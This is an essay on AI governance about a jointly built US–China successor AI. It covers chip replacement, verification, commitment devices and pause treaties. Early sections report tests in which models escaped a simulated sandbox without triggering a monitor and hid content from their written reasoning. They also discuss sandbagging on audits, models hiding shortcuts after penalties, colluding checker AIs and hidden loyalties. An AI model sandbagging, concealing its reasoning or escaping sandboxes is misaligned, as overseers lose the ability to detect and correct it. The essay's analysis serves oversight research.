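*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

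In another test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an AI can reach or do. The monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the many runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Even so, an inspector who relied on a log of a successor's actions would have less reason for confidence than a year earlier.

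Training could also make written reasoning less informative. If developers penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut, it might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. Someone who read only the transcripts would think the model had improved. One side in a joint project could apply such a penalty deliberately, without changing the agreed objective.

Auditors try to find problems before a model goes into use, but a model may sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. A successor that could sandbag might hide a dangerous ability from both of its makers, or from only one. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), which draws on 25 expert interviews, considers how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation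 could deteriorate.

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a network, would be a more direct way to check a successor's goals. Duclaux and colleagues expect it to help AIs reason about each other's behaviour, but say much work remains to connect their small programs to large language models. AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. For now, developers can gather evidence about what a network will do, but they can't guarantee its behaviour.

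### Tools that a rival may have shaped

A company checking its own model worries mainly about accidents and the model itself. It can usually trust its staff, training data and software. But A and B each have to consider that the other may be sabotaging the project. If A supplies the monitor that reads the successor's reasoning, B has to ask whether A has trained the monitor to overlook something.

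Each side could test the successor with its own tools and have the right to reject it. But if A learned how B's tools worked, it could train the successor to pass B's tests before B ran them. B could keep some tests secret, but if it then announced that the successor had failed one, A couldn't tell whether B had found a real problem or wanted an excuse to reopen negotiations. If both sides relied on AIs to do the checking, they would also have to worry that these AIs were colluding for their own ends.

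A formal proof avoids part of this problem because its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Duclaux and colleagues used Claude models to write most of a formal proof library of about 159,000 lines. Nobody has to trust Claude, because a program called the Lean kernel checks every theorem. A and B could each write their own checker and see whether both accepted the same proof.

They would still have to agree on what the proof was about. Duclaux and colleagues rely on an existing library of logic and ten definitions of their own, and an error in one of those definitions could make a correct proof misleading. FairBot's crucial property, that it never holds back against a program that races, is easy to state precisely. Defining "enforces the treaty fairly" for a neural network acting in the real world is much harder. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner consider it an open question whether even ordinary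 code written by language models can meet safety proofs that a computer can check.

The two sides could try to limit what they need to prove. For example, a simple program could control which machines and weapons the network can access, and both sides could prove that the program never grants access outside the treaty's terms. The proof would not rule out every way around the program, such as persuading a human operator to make an exception. A capable network with a hidden loyalty might also respect the limits for years and act only when it had enough power to succeed.

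## Transferring power to the new agent in stages

Even if both sides trust the new agent, neither will want to be the first to put it in charge. Suppose A hands its data centres and weapons to the new agent on Monday, and B promises to do the same on Friday. For four days A can't threaten B, some of A's machines are offline while engineers install the agent, and A's defence depends on an AI that is untested in combat. Meanwhile, B still controls all its own data centres and weapons and can break its promise.

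One answer is to hand over in small, matched steps. The scenario *AI 2027* describes how this might work.

### Replacing the chips

In the scenario, the American and Chinese superintelligences that design Consensus-1 also design hardware for it. These AIs are partly bargaining for themselves, but two governments could follow the same procedure:

1. The two sides design chips that can run only the joint successor.
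2. Chip factories switch to making them. The chips are tamper-evident, so an inspector can see if someone has interfered with one.
3. Each side replaces its old chips gradually, under international monitoring, at a pace that lets both finish at about the same time.
4. Both sides replace their most important chips first, so that breaking the deal becomes costly early on.

The leaders agree to the treaty in July 2028, the factories are converting by August, and by October the new chips make up a significant minority of the total. The whole process takes several months.

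The two sides don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of chips in both countries run the new agent, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own machines. In an appendix's example, a side that breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete has to fight 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its rival's at once.

### A model of the handover

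A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the incentives change during the transfer. It assumes that all military power runs on AI chips and that each side starts with one unit of power. If A breaks the deal after both sides have replaced a fraction $f$ of their chips, its old chips give it $1-f$ units. It faces B's whole unit plus its own replaced chips, a total of $1+f$. A would have 0.7 units against 1.3 with 30% of the chips replaced, and 0.2 against 1.8 with 80% replaced.

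B's replaced chips don't change this sum, because they oppose A whichever AI they run. A is held back by the number of its own chips it has replaced. If B had replaced 30% of its chips and A none, A could still attack at even odds, but B would be attacking with only 0.7 against 1.3. Each side would therefore like the other to replace its chips faster, so they need to keep pace with each other.

Now suppose A is twice as strong as B. A has $2(1-f)$ against $1+2f$, so it keeps the advantage until both have replaced 25%. A schedule in which A replaces its first 25% before B replaces anything may be better than equal percentages. A would take little risk, since B would have one unit against two if it attacked. But A would be giving up its lead, and would probably want a larger share of the deal in return.

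More generally, a side that is $s$ times as strong as its rival loses the advantage when

$$f = \frac{s-1}{2s}$$

This fraction is always less than one half, because once a side has replaced half its chips, the new chips can match the old ones, and the rival's forces give the new chips the advantage.

A stronger side can still do better by keeping the deal than by attacking. If breaking the deal leads to a fight that one side wins outright, then under the payoffs from the AI race (3 for a mutual pause, 4 for winning, 0 for submitting), attacking is worthwhile only for a side with more than a 75% chance of winning. If each side's chance equals its share of the total power, a side that is twice as strong starts at 67% and should never attack. A side that is four times as strong starts at 80%, but its chance drops to 75% once it has replaced about 6% of its chips. On these assumptions, even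 small early steps can remove the incentive to attack.

### Where the handover could fail

The assumptions are generous. The table shows when the side that breaks the deal would lose its advantage if one or two of them were changed.

| Situation | It commands | Against | It loses the advantage at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sides | $1-f$ | $1+f$ | The first replacement |
| It is twice as strong | $2(1-f)$ | $1+2f$ | 25% |
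| It is twice as strong and has hidden another 5% | $2(1-f)+0.1$ | $1+2f$ | 27.5% |
| Equal sides, but a surprise attack destroys half of what opposes it | $1-f$ | $(1+f)/2$ | 33% |
| It is twice as strong and first switches off its own replaced chips | $2(1-f)$ | $1$ | 50% |
| Equal sides, but it secretly controls every replaced chip | $1+f$ | $1-f$ | Never |

The first months are the most dangerous. If replacing the chips takes a year at a steady pace, a side that is twice as strong keeps its advantage for three months. If it can also destroy half of the opposing forces in a surprise attack, its chance of winning stays above 75% until it has replaced 10% of its chips, so attacking would be in its interest for about five weeks.

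Replacing the most important chips first shortens this period. If the first tenth of the chips ran a third of the military, replacing them would have the same effect as $f$ = 0.33. But each side would have to tell its rival which machines matter most, and the successor would take over the most sensitive systems before it had any record of running less sensitive ones.

The replaced chips are also on the territory of the government they are supposed to restrain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, describes a safeguard in which chips are gathered in monitored facilities where an operator can cut the power from a single point. A government that wanted to break the deal could use the same switch, which would deprive both itself and the successor of those chips. A side ten times as strong as its rival could then keep its advantage until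 it had replaced 90% of its chips. This is a good reason to aim to replace a large majority of the chips and not just half.

Old chips in storage cause a similar problem, because their owner could reinstall them. The two sides would have to destroy the chips or guard them jointly.

The last row of the table shows the most serious case. If A can secretly control every chip of the new design, it controls 1.3 against 0.7 when the replacement is 30% complete, and everything when it is finished. A staged transfer protects each side from a rival that stops halfway, but not from a flaw in the agent or the chip, because each stage gives more power to whoever can exploit that flaw.

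The model also leaves out military forces that don't depend on data centres, such as soldiers and nuclear weapons. These would remain under human control unless the two sides handed them over too. If one country attacked the other halfway through the transfer, the victim could still retaliate. But a government could also replace every chip it owned and still be able to start a war.

Hidden computing power makes little difference to a fight, as the third row shows, but it matters more for research. *AI 2027* assumes that a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research at roughly 5% of the former speed. If all other AI research stopped, the cheating country would gain the equivalent of about 18 days of progress in a year, or a full year in 20 years. According to the scenario's verification appendix, this is tolerable in the short run, but a long shutdown would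 probably favour whichever side is better at smuggling and spying.

The handover is also supposed to solve the problem of hidden data centres. Once most of a country's infrastructure runs the successor, the successor has a duty to find and expose any that the country is hiding. This is plausible if the successor can see electricity use, purchases and communications, but it doesn't help at the beginning.

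### Waiting for the new chips

A 2026 follow-up scenario, written with help from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is less optimistic about the timing. Robots have not yet transformed manufacturing when the AIs agree to build a joint successor, and the AIs estimate that making enough of the new chips will take nearly a year.

In the meantime, the world has to enforce the deal by cruder methods. Governments shut down about 90% of AI computing power. They cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so the chips can answer users' questions but can't train new models. Intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared computing power below 5% of the total.

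This is bearable only because just 13% of AI computing power served outside users before the shutdown. Companies still have to ration access and withdraw their most expensive models. The economy is in disarray, and some people talk about leaving the treaty. The first new chips arrive in the spring, and by the end of the year most of the world's AI chips run the successor.

These costs are so high largely because switching chips off is the easiest thing to verify. An inspector can see that a machine has no power without learning anything about the software on it. Cutting cables is also fairly practical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes limits on the speed of connections between chips as a promising way to allow everyday use while blocking large training runs. It says existing technology would probably be enough, although the approach has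 many drawbacks.

Until the first new chips are running, $f$ is zero. Governments still own the machines they have switched off and could switch them on again. The deal therefore depends on inspectors and the threat of retaliation, like any other arms treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous development without a joint successor, and acknowledge a similar weakness. As long as the chips exist, a country that broke the agreement might move quickly and leave others little time to respond. If the world dismantled its chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

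Two powers would have to rely on inspections for a year to reach the stage where the successor takes over. If they could do that, they might wonder whether they needed a successor at all. The best reason for having one is that they might trust inspections for one year but not for fifty. That is reasonable, but it makes the joint successor a way to extend a working treaty, not a substitute for one.

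### Finding and tracking chips in 2026

Both scenarios let superintelligent AIs solve the engineering problems. Current technology is much less advanced, although it is improving.

The first task is to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Researchers have used public information to trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but about a million chips may be unaccounted for. That is 5% of the total, which is roughly the scenario's upper limit. Intelligence agencies may know more than the public, but governments would have much stronger reasons to hide chips once a treaty was coming.

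Larger sites are easier for outsiders to find. Researchers usually measure a site's size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts of power and large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one satellite study, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, though the sample contained only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner is actively hiding it.

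*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more hopeful. It agrees that no single tool would defeat a determined state, but argues that governments could expose a hidden network by combining chip tracking, whistleblowers, financial investigations and ordinary spying. Finding just one site would give investigators evidence about the rest.

New chips should be easier to track than old ones, because only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and ASML makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them. The two sides could monitor every new chip from the factory to the data centre, or stop production if that failed, but they would still have to deal with existing chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if new chips soon outnumber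 them. The treaty they propose would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place outside monitored facilities.

Nothing like this exists yet. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. The day before his testimony, Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers.

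Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The chip industry's association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

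The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the government up to a year to impose the requirement, and periodic inspections would be one way to meet it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move chips before an inspection they knew was coming. Even a stricter law of this kind would fall well short of what a handover needs, because the bill covers chips sent to foreign countries or transferred within them and wouldn't show China what was in American data centres.

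### Chips that run only one agent

Part of the technology for the new chips already exists. Chips with a security feature called secure boot check a digital signature before running any software. If only the joint successor had a valid signature, the chip would in principle run nothing else.

The two sides would have to decide who could sign updates to the agent. If every update needed both signatures, either side could block a repair. If they destroyed the signing keys, neither could install a different agent later, but nobody could fix the one they had.

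They would also have to trust the chip itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the work still needed. Inspectors need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches the agreed design. Engineers need to develop secure designs that outsiders can examine, and chipmakers need to adopt them. Someone also has to design and manufacture tamper-proof enclosures for servers. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to meet every challenge they identified, but they expect cheaters to be able to get around the hardware checks until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that existing chips without good security may need replacing.

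More than a year later, some of the basic parts still don't exist. Monitors built into a chip need a tamper-resistant way to report what the chip is doing, and software that can prove nobody has altered it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham report in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that neither is available. Scher and colleagues also say remote checks are at an early stage, and would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

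The concentration of chipmaking makes it easier to watch the production of chips for a joint successor. But a factory that makes the new chips for both sides would also be the ideal place to build in a secret means of control. If someone did this, each further replacement would increase the danger.

### What a power meter can reveal

While the two sides wait for the new chips, they could use simpler devices to check what the old chips are doing. An inspector who doesn't trust the owner's hardware can attach a meter to the power cable. Training a large model produces a recognisable pattern in power use, because about once a second the chips switch between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less.

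Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a program to follow this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. They then tried eight ways to hide the training. Only one, varying the amount of work in each cycle by extreme amounts, worked well. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but the program still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small experiments, training disguised this way also needed roughly two to four times as much computing power, because the model learned less efficiently.

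These are strong results for such a simple device, but the power readings came from a simulation, not a real data centre. Other machines with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm.

A probe next to the chip picks up much more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested one on a single real chip, using 1,610 recordings, including 680 of attempts to disguise the work. According to Kimpson and colleagues, such probes can distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy, although some disguised work still escapes detection. Inspectors would need a probe for each chip they wanted to watch, while a single meter can cover a whole building.

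Measuring how much work the chips do is harder than recognising training. In tests on Nvidia's older A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a less precise number format that runs faster. The 116% is a worst case, but a schedule designed to use the same energy as work with nothing hidden could still hide at least 41%. The strictest extra checks, which included rerunning the declared work under known conditions, lowered the upper limit on hidden work to 5.9%. Any such work would be in addition to the 5% that the scenario allows for undeclared chips.

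Meters are therefore most useful for enforcing a halt to training while the two sides wait, and much less useful for confirming the handover. A government that broke the deal halfway through wouldn't need to train anything, because it would run the military AIs it already had. Their power use could look much the same as the joint successor's. Inspectors would need to know which software each chip was running to tell them apart, and that depends on secure chips that nobody has built yet.

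## Making the new agent hold back from irreversible moves

If the handover succeeds and one agent runs most of the chips in both countries, the two powers no longer race each other. But the agent could still make the irreversible moves they feared from each other, such as claiming distant star systems, and it could start right away.

### When a merged agent would wait

A merged agent waits only if waiting scores higher on its combined goals. Suppose that settling space now would give each party 10 units of utility. If the agent instead waits while both parties work out what they want, each gets 12 if no outsider moves first, but only 2 if one does. The outsider might be a third country or an AI that has escaped from its developers.

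Let $q$ be the chance that an outsider moves first. Waiting is then worth

$$12(1-q)+2q = 12-10q$$

to each party. This is more than 10 only if $q$ is below 0.2, so the agent waits only if the chance of no outside move is above 80%. Both parties have the same scores, so changing their weights makes no difference.

The length of the wait matters too. If outsiders have a 5% chance of moving in any given year, the chance that none of them moves is 81% over four years and 77% over five. If the parties need that chance to be at least 80%, they could take four years to think, but not five. If the yearly chance were 1%, they could take 22 years.

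A merged agent also takes on its makers' impatience. If both parties value a benefit 5% less for each year they wait for it, 12 units in four years are worth about 9.8 today. The agent would then wait three years at most, even if there were no outsiders.

Merging removes one reason to hurry. Before the merger, A has to account for the risk that B will move first. If A thinks that risk is 30%, and that everyone else together adds another 10%, waiting scores 8.3, so A should act. After the merger, only the 10% remains and waiting scores 11, so the new agent holds back. It could lower the risk further by policing everyone else, but that might require taking decisive power over them, which is itself an irreversible move.

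### What the pause would be for

The 12 in the example depends on time to think being valuable. *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, a post by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the main argument that it is. Deliberation lets people become who they want to be, and delegate decisions to an AI only when they trust its judgement more than their own. Competition pushes them to get good at winning fights and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. If AI speeds up competition, the values that helped someone win may be the ones that shape the future.

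Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could stop competing while they settle what they want. Christiano calls this a tall order, because they would have to halt all fighting and any economic development that could give one of them an advantage later. His preferred stopgap is to have AIs compete on behalf of Alice and Bob and keep the two safe while they deliberate separately. A pause is the special case of this arrangement in which they finish deliberating before the competition starts.

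A joint successor could make the full pause easier. If one agent holds all the resources and the contract fixes the shares, Alice loses nothing by thinking more slowly than Bob.

In the comments, one reader asked how this would work in space, where competition favours settling as fast as possible and some ships would travel so far apart that their passengers could never again communicate or deliberate together. Christiano replied that strong global coordination would probably come first, and that each year of delay would lose only about a billionth of the total value. A thousand-year pause would therefore lose one part in a million, so the merged agent's only serious reason to hurry would be the outsiders. But Christiano was unsure that anyone would pause long enough for biological humans to deliberate. The original post had imagined a pause of ten years or more, perhaps a generation, which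 Christiano conceded might not be realistic.

Dai doubted that deliberation works without competition. Good habits of reasoning may have spread largely because societies without them were conquered or copied their rivals to avoid conquest. Dai suggested that without that pressure, those habits might drift as randomly as clothing fashions. Dai thought bad deliberation could easily waste more than half of the future's potential value, while Christiano guessed about 20%.

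Neither had data for these figures, but the disagreement affects the case for waiting. If the parties' judgement got worse during half of all long pauses, and they then made choices worth 8 instead of 12, waiting would be worth 10 on average. The agent would then gain nothing by waiting, even if no outsider could ever move.

### Three ways to write restraint in

Since the combined goals may not favour waiting, the designers would have to add restraint. They could reward the agent for keeping options open, forbid certain actions, or require it to get both parties' consent before it ends the pause.

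A reward is the most flexible method. With a bonus of $b$ for waiting, the agent waits as long as $q$ is below $(2+b)/10$, so a bonus of 3 raises the limit from 20% to 50%. The agent can still act if an outsider is about to seize everything, but both parties have to trust its estimate of that risk. A bonus of 8 or more makes it wait whatever the risk, which amounts to a ban. The designers would also have to specify whose options count. An agent that scored the options left to humanity as a whole might take control of every other country to stop anyone from closing them off.

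A list of forbidden acts is easier to check in advance, and it holds even if the parties' weights shift. But it covers only the acts the designers thought of, and they must also decide whether the agent should stop others from committing them. If the agent only refrains, both parties get 2 whenever an outsider makes a forbidden move.

A consent rule can cover acts that nobody foresaw, but it also lets each party demand something in return for its consent. Suppose ending a pause on irreversible moves would bring A 2 units of resources and B 10. A could refuse until B promised it half of B's gain. With only two parties, no voting rule is neutral, because either party alone can prolong a pause that lasts until both agree to lift it, or end one that lapses unless both renew it.

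Each method has trouble with at least some of the moves that people worry about most.

| Move | Reward for open options | Forbidden acts | Consent of both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims on space | The agent launches once outsiders seem likely to | A ban on settlements might miss a probe that can build one later | Either party can block expansion for ever |
| More capable AI | The agent may decide it needs an upgrade to keep watch on outsiders | A limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve | The parties may not understand what they are approving |
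| Decisive weapons | An unused weapon closes off nothing yet, so the agent may build it | The list misses weapons that nobody has imagined | Consent may come too late during an attack |
| Permanent constitutions | The reward counts heavily against them | The ban has to exempt the agent's own contract or else forbid it | Two governments can bind everyone who comes after them |

Permanent constitutions are the most awkward case, because a contract that nobody can change is itself an irreversible move. Christiano leans towards "paternalistic" limits on some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible, even if people want to make them. For a joint successor, this might mean that some choices stay off limits for a set period even when both governments consent.

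The designers could combine the methods by banning a few acts outright for a fixed term, requiring consent for anything else that looks irreversible, and using the reward only to choose among the remaining acts. Each party would still lose 8 units under the ban if the agent saw an outsider coming and could have moved first. An emergency exception would avoid that loss, but then the agent would decide what counts as an emergency.

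### Who decides what counts as irreversible

A consent rule works only if the agent knows when to ask. A merged agent that stands to gain from expansion has a reason to classify a launch as a survey so that it doesn't have to ask. A treaty-bound agent has less to gain from expansion, but it still has to interpret its instructions to decide when it needs consent.

The parties could leave such judgements to a separate body. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers this for an ordinary treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. A council of experts could decide when it was safe to raise the cap. But one government might worry most about unemployment and another about rogue AI, and either might be more cautious than the council. Both would see its decisions as a loss of sovereignty.

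People would also try to manipulate whatever test the council used. Finke points out that companies wanting the cap raised would try to satisfy the test's wording regardless of its purpose. If the test were a long period without AI accidents, anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident.

Restrictions that take effect quickly and are easy to undo can limit the damage from mistakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that lets the head of a technical body change key thresholds in an emergency. According to MIRI's *Summary*, such a change lasts at most 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A joint successor could similarly add a doubtful act to its forbidden list at once and remove it a month later unless both governments confirmed the ban.

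In a comment on Forethought's essay about early deals, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. This would avoid locking in today's definitions, but whoever interpreted the principles would hold much of the power the parties had tried to divide.

Waiting can be irreversible too, though rules like these tend to treat doing nothing as safe. If someone dies during a pause, and a better AI could have cured their disease, they have lost every option. The insurance-like deals that Forethought describes are possible only while nobody knows who will win, so a ban on permanent agreements could rule them out for good. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, warn that AI chips will spread and governments may build secret facilities if the world puts off a halt. Once someone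 has trained a dangerous model, controlling new training is no longer enough, because inspectors also have to watch for anyone running a copy.

### Build it together, or agree not to build it

All of these designs assume that developers can make a superintelligence follow a rule, and the appendix to *AI 2027* acknowledges this. But many people want a pause because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence do that. A joint successor might later hold back from claiming space, but it can't secure a pause on the creation of superintelligence, because it is itself a superintelligence. If its makers build it too early, it may be as dangerous as anything they would have built alone.

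This problem came up in March 2026, after a commenter named OscarD suggested the US–China "consensus" superintelligence in reply to Forethought's essay. In the simpler version, each country would have some influence in the agent's "moral parliament", a way of weighing moral views as if each had seats.

In the more ambitious version, the two countries would agree on some core moral precepts, or just on a process of moral reflection. They would then design a moral curriculum with many Western and Chinese texts, train the AI on it, and let the AI do as it saw fit. OscarD assumes each side sincerely thinks it is right, so one would expect good moral training to lead to liberalism and the other would expect it to lead to socialism with Chinese characteristics. Both would expect to get most of what they want, which makes the deal more attractive.

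This is the bet on the cake's colour again, with much higher stakes. The two sides can't both be right about where the training leads, and the side that is wrong would find out after giving up its power. The deal depends on the kind of unanimity that Gilboa and colleagues call spurious.

OscarD also expects a joint project to reduce racing and free up money for safety, and points out that the agent could enforce its own deal. OscarD concedes in the comment that the idea is far outside what politicians would currently consider.

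Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, they should agree not to build it until there was a broad consensus on how to do so safely. A global agreement on what it should do could come after that.

The handover problem supports Dickens's view, because two countries that could rely on inspections until a joint successor took over could also enforce a ban. But the ban would have to rely on inspections for much longer, which supports OscarD's view.

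The disagreement depends on how likely a ban is to hold and how likely a joint superintelligence is to turn out as intended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the superintelligence is worth 12 to each country if it turns out as intended and 0 if it doesn't, while a ban is worth 10 if it holds and 1 if it collapses into a race. If the ban has a 10% chance of collapsing, its expected value is 9.1, and building jointly is better only if the chance of success is above 76%. *Plan A* estimates a 48% chance that its own agreement will collapse or be seriously impaired. If the ban is equally fragile and any such failure leads to a race, the required chance of success falls to 47%. Someone who trusts treaties and doubts that alignment is close to solved should side with Dickens. The case for OscarD's proposal gets stronger as alignment methods improve, which is also a reason not to start yet.

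A joint project can also follow a halt. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting their proposed halt.

### A pause that governments enforce

MIRI's draft is the most detailed plan for a pause without a joint agent. It limits the scale of training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

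| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train, four times the maximum, and by 2025 about 30 models had used more than $10^{25}$. The limits also fit the draft's rule against keeping more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At half their usual peak speed, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to reach the monitored threshold and about four years to reach the prohibited one.

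A fixed threshold weakens as algorithms improve. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a run at the limit could match one that would need 243 times as much computation today. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saved about two years' worth of computation. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but consider it necessary, and they think it is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

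Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China initially form an executive council that acts only unanimously. A training run in the monitored range needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. If a country appears to be building superintelligence, the draft permits sanctions and, when other methods fail or in an emergency, targeted cyber or military attacks.

Each country can leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year, the council can take steps to stop the departing country from keeping the means to build superintelligence. Finke recommends only four months' notice, because building a leading data centre has taken as little as four months. If a country outside the treaty starts building one, the members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country.

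The two proposals also differ on what happens if nobody can agree. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until the danger has passed, which could take decades. Under Finke's plan, a new organisation would spend five years proposing conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members still couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

Outsiders are a serious problem for either version. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause on anyone else, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. By the logic of the waiting example, the two powers would then have a strong reason to resume.

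Governments that agree to a pause could also change their minds. Finke reviews earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that none specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly deal with countries that want to leave early, as the United States did in 2002 with a treaty limiting missile defences. A treaty-bound agent could keep enforcing a pause even after the governments changed their minds. But governments could start MIRI's pause before anyone had solved alignment, and a treaty-bound agent can't help them at that stage.

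Requiring a global project before the pause can end may create new problems. Finke notes that such a project could become powerful compared with any single member, so governments might not want to create it. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the pause by staying out.

### Weaker devices for the years before

Some commitment devices don't require a fully trusted superintelligence. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose that each state keep its own AI agents but design them to refuse any action that would violate a chosen treaty. The agents would otherwise obey their government. A treaty could forbid them to attack critical infrastructure, support a coup or carry out AI research at uncontrollable speed.

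Nobody hands over power under this plan, so the parties don't have to agree on weights or shares. It also deals with a problem that human inspectors can't easily solve. A government may direct millions of AI agents and not want foreigners to read their instructions, but a rival might be content to verify that the agents would refuse to cheat.

The agents would have to interpret the treaty well, though. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest having the agents reason in writing about whether an action is legal before taking it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions whether an AI can really reflect on legal issues and reach a decision this way. AISI's findings are another reason for doubt, because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do.

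A government could also replace the agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that promise not to build AI above a certain level of ability without adequate safeguards, as long as others do the same. It notes that if the promise depends on changes to an agent's parameters, the user can shut that agent down. Treaty-following AI therefore binds a state only as far as the state depends on it. A government that had given most of its work to such agents would need time to switch to others, and its rivals might notice the switch.

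Shared control of hardware would bind governments more directly. Finke describes proposals in which the members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would let each member respond quickly to cheating, but it would also let them threaten each other's economies during unrelated disputes.

The rivals could also build monitors together, such as a small program that reads a data centre's records and reports only whether someone has broken the rules. Building it together matters because the host has to know that it reveals nothing else, and the rival has to know that the host hasn't rigged it. A hidden flaw can't produce a coup, because the monitor has no power to seize anything, but it could hide a violation long enough for the cheat to win. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that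 states may spend billions of dollars trying to defeat such checks.

### Where US–China talks stood in late 2026

The Chinese and American governments have been discussing AI on and off for more than two years. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the talks back to a first official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must always control nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to launch a new dialogue between their governments.

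In September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out controls on chip exports. Within a week, both governments had agreed to a channel for such alerts, although Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit where they announced it. The White House announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while Beijing announced one on AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

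Bessent said in November that the countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

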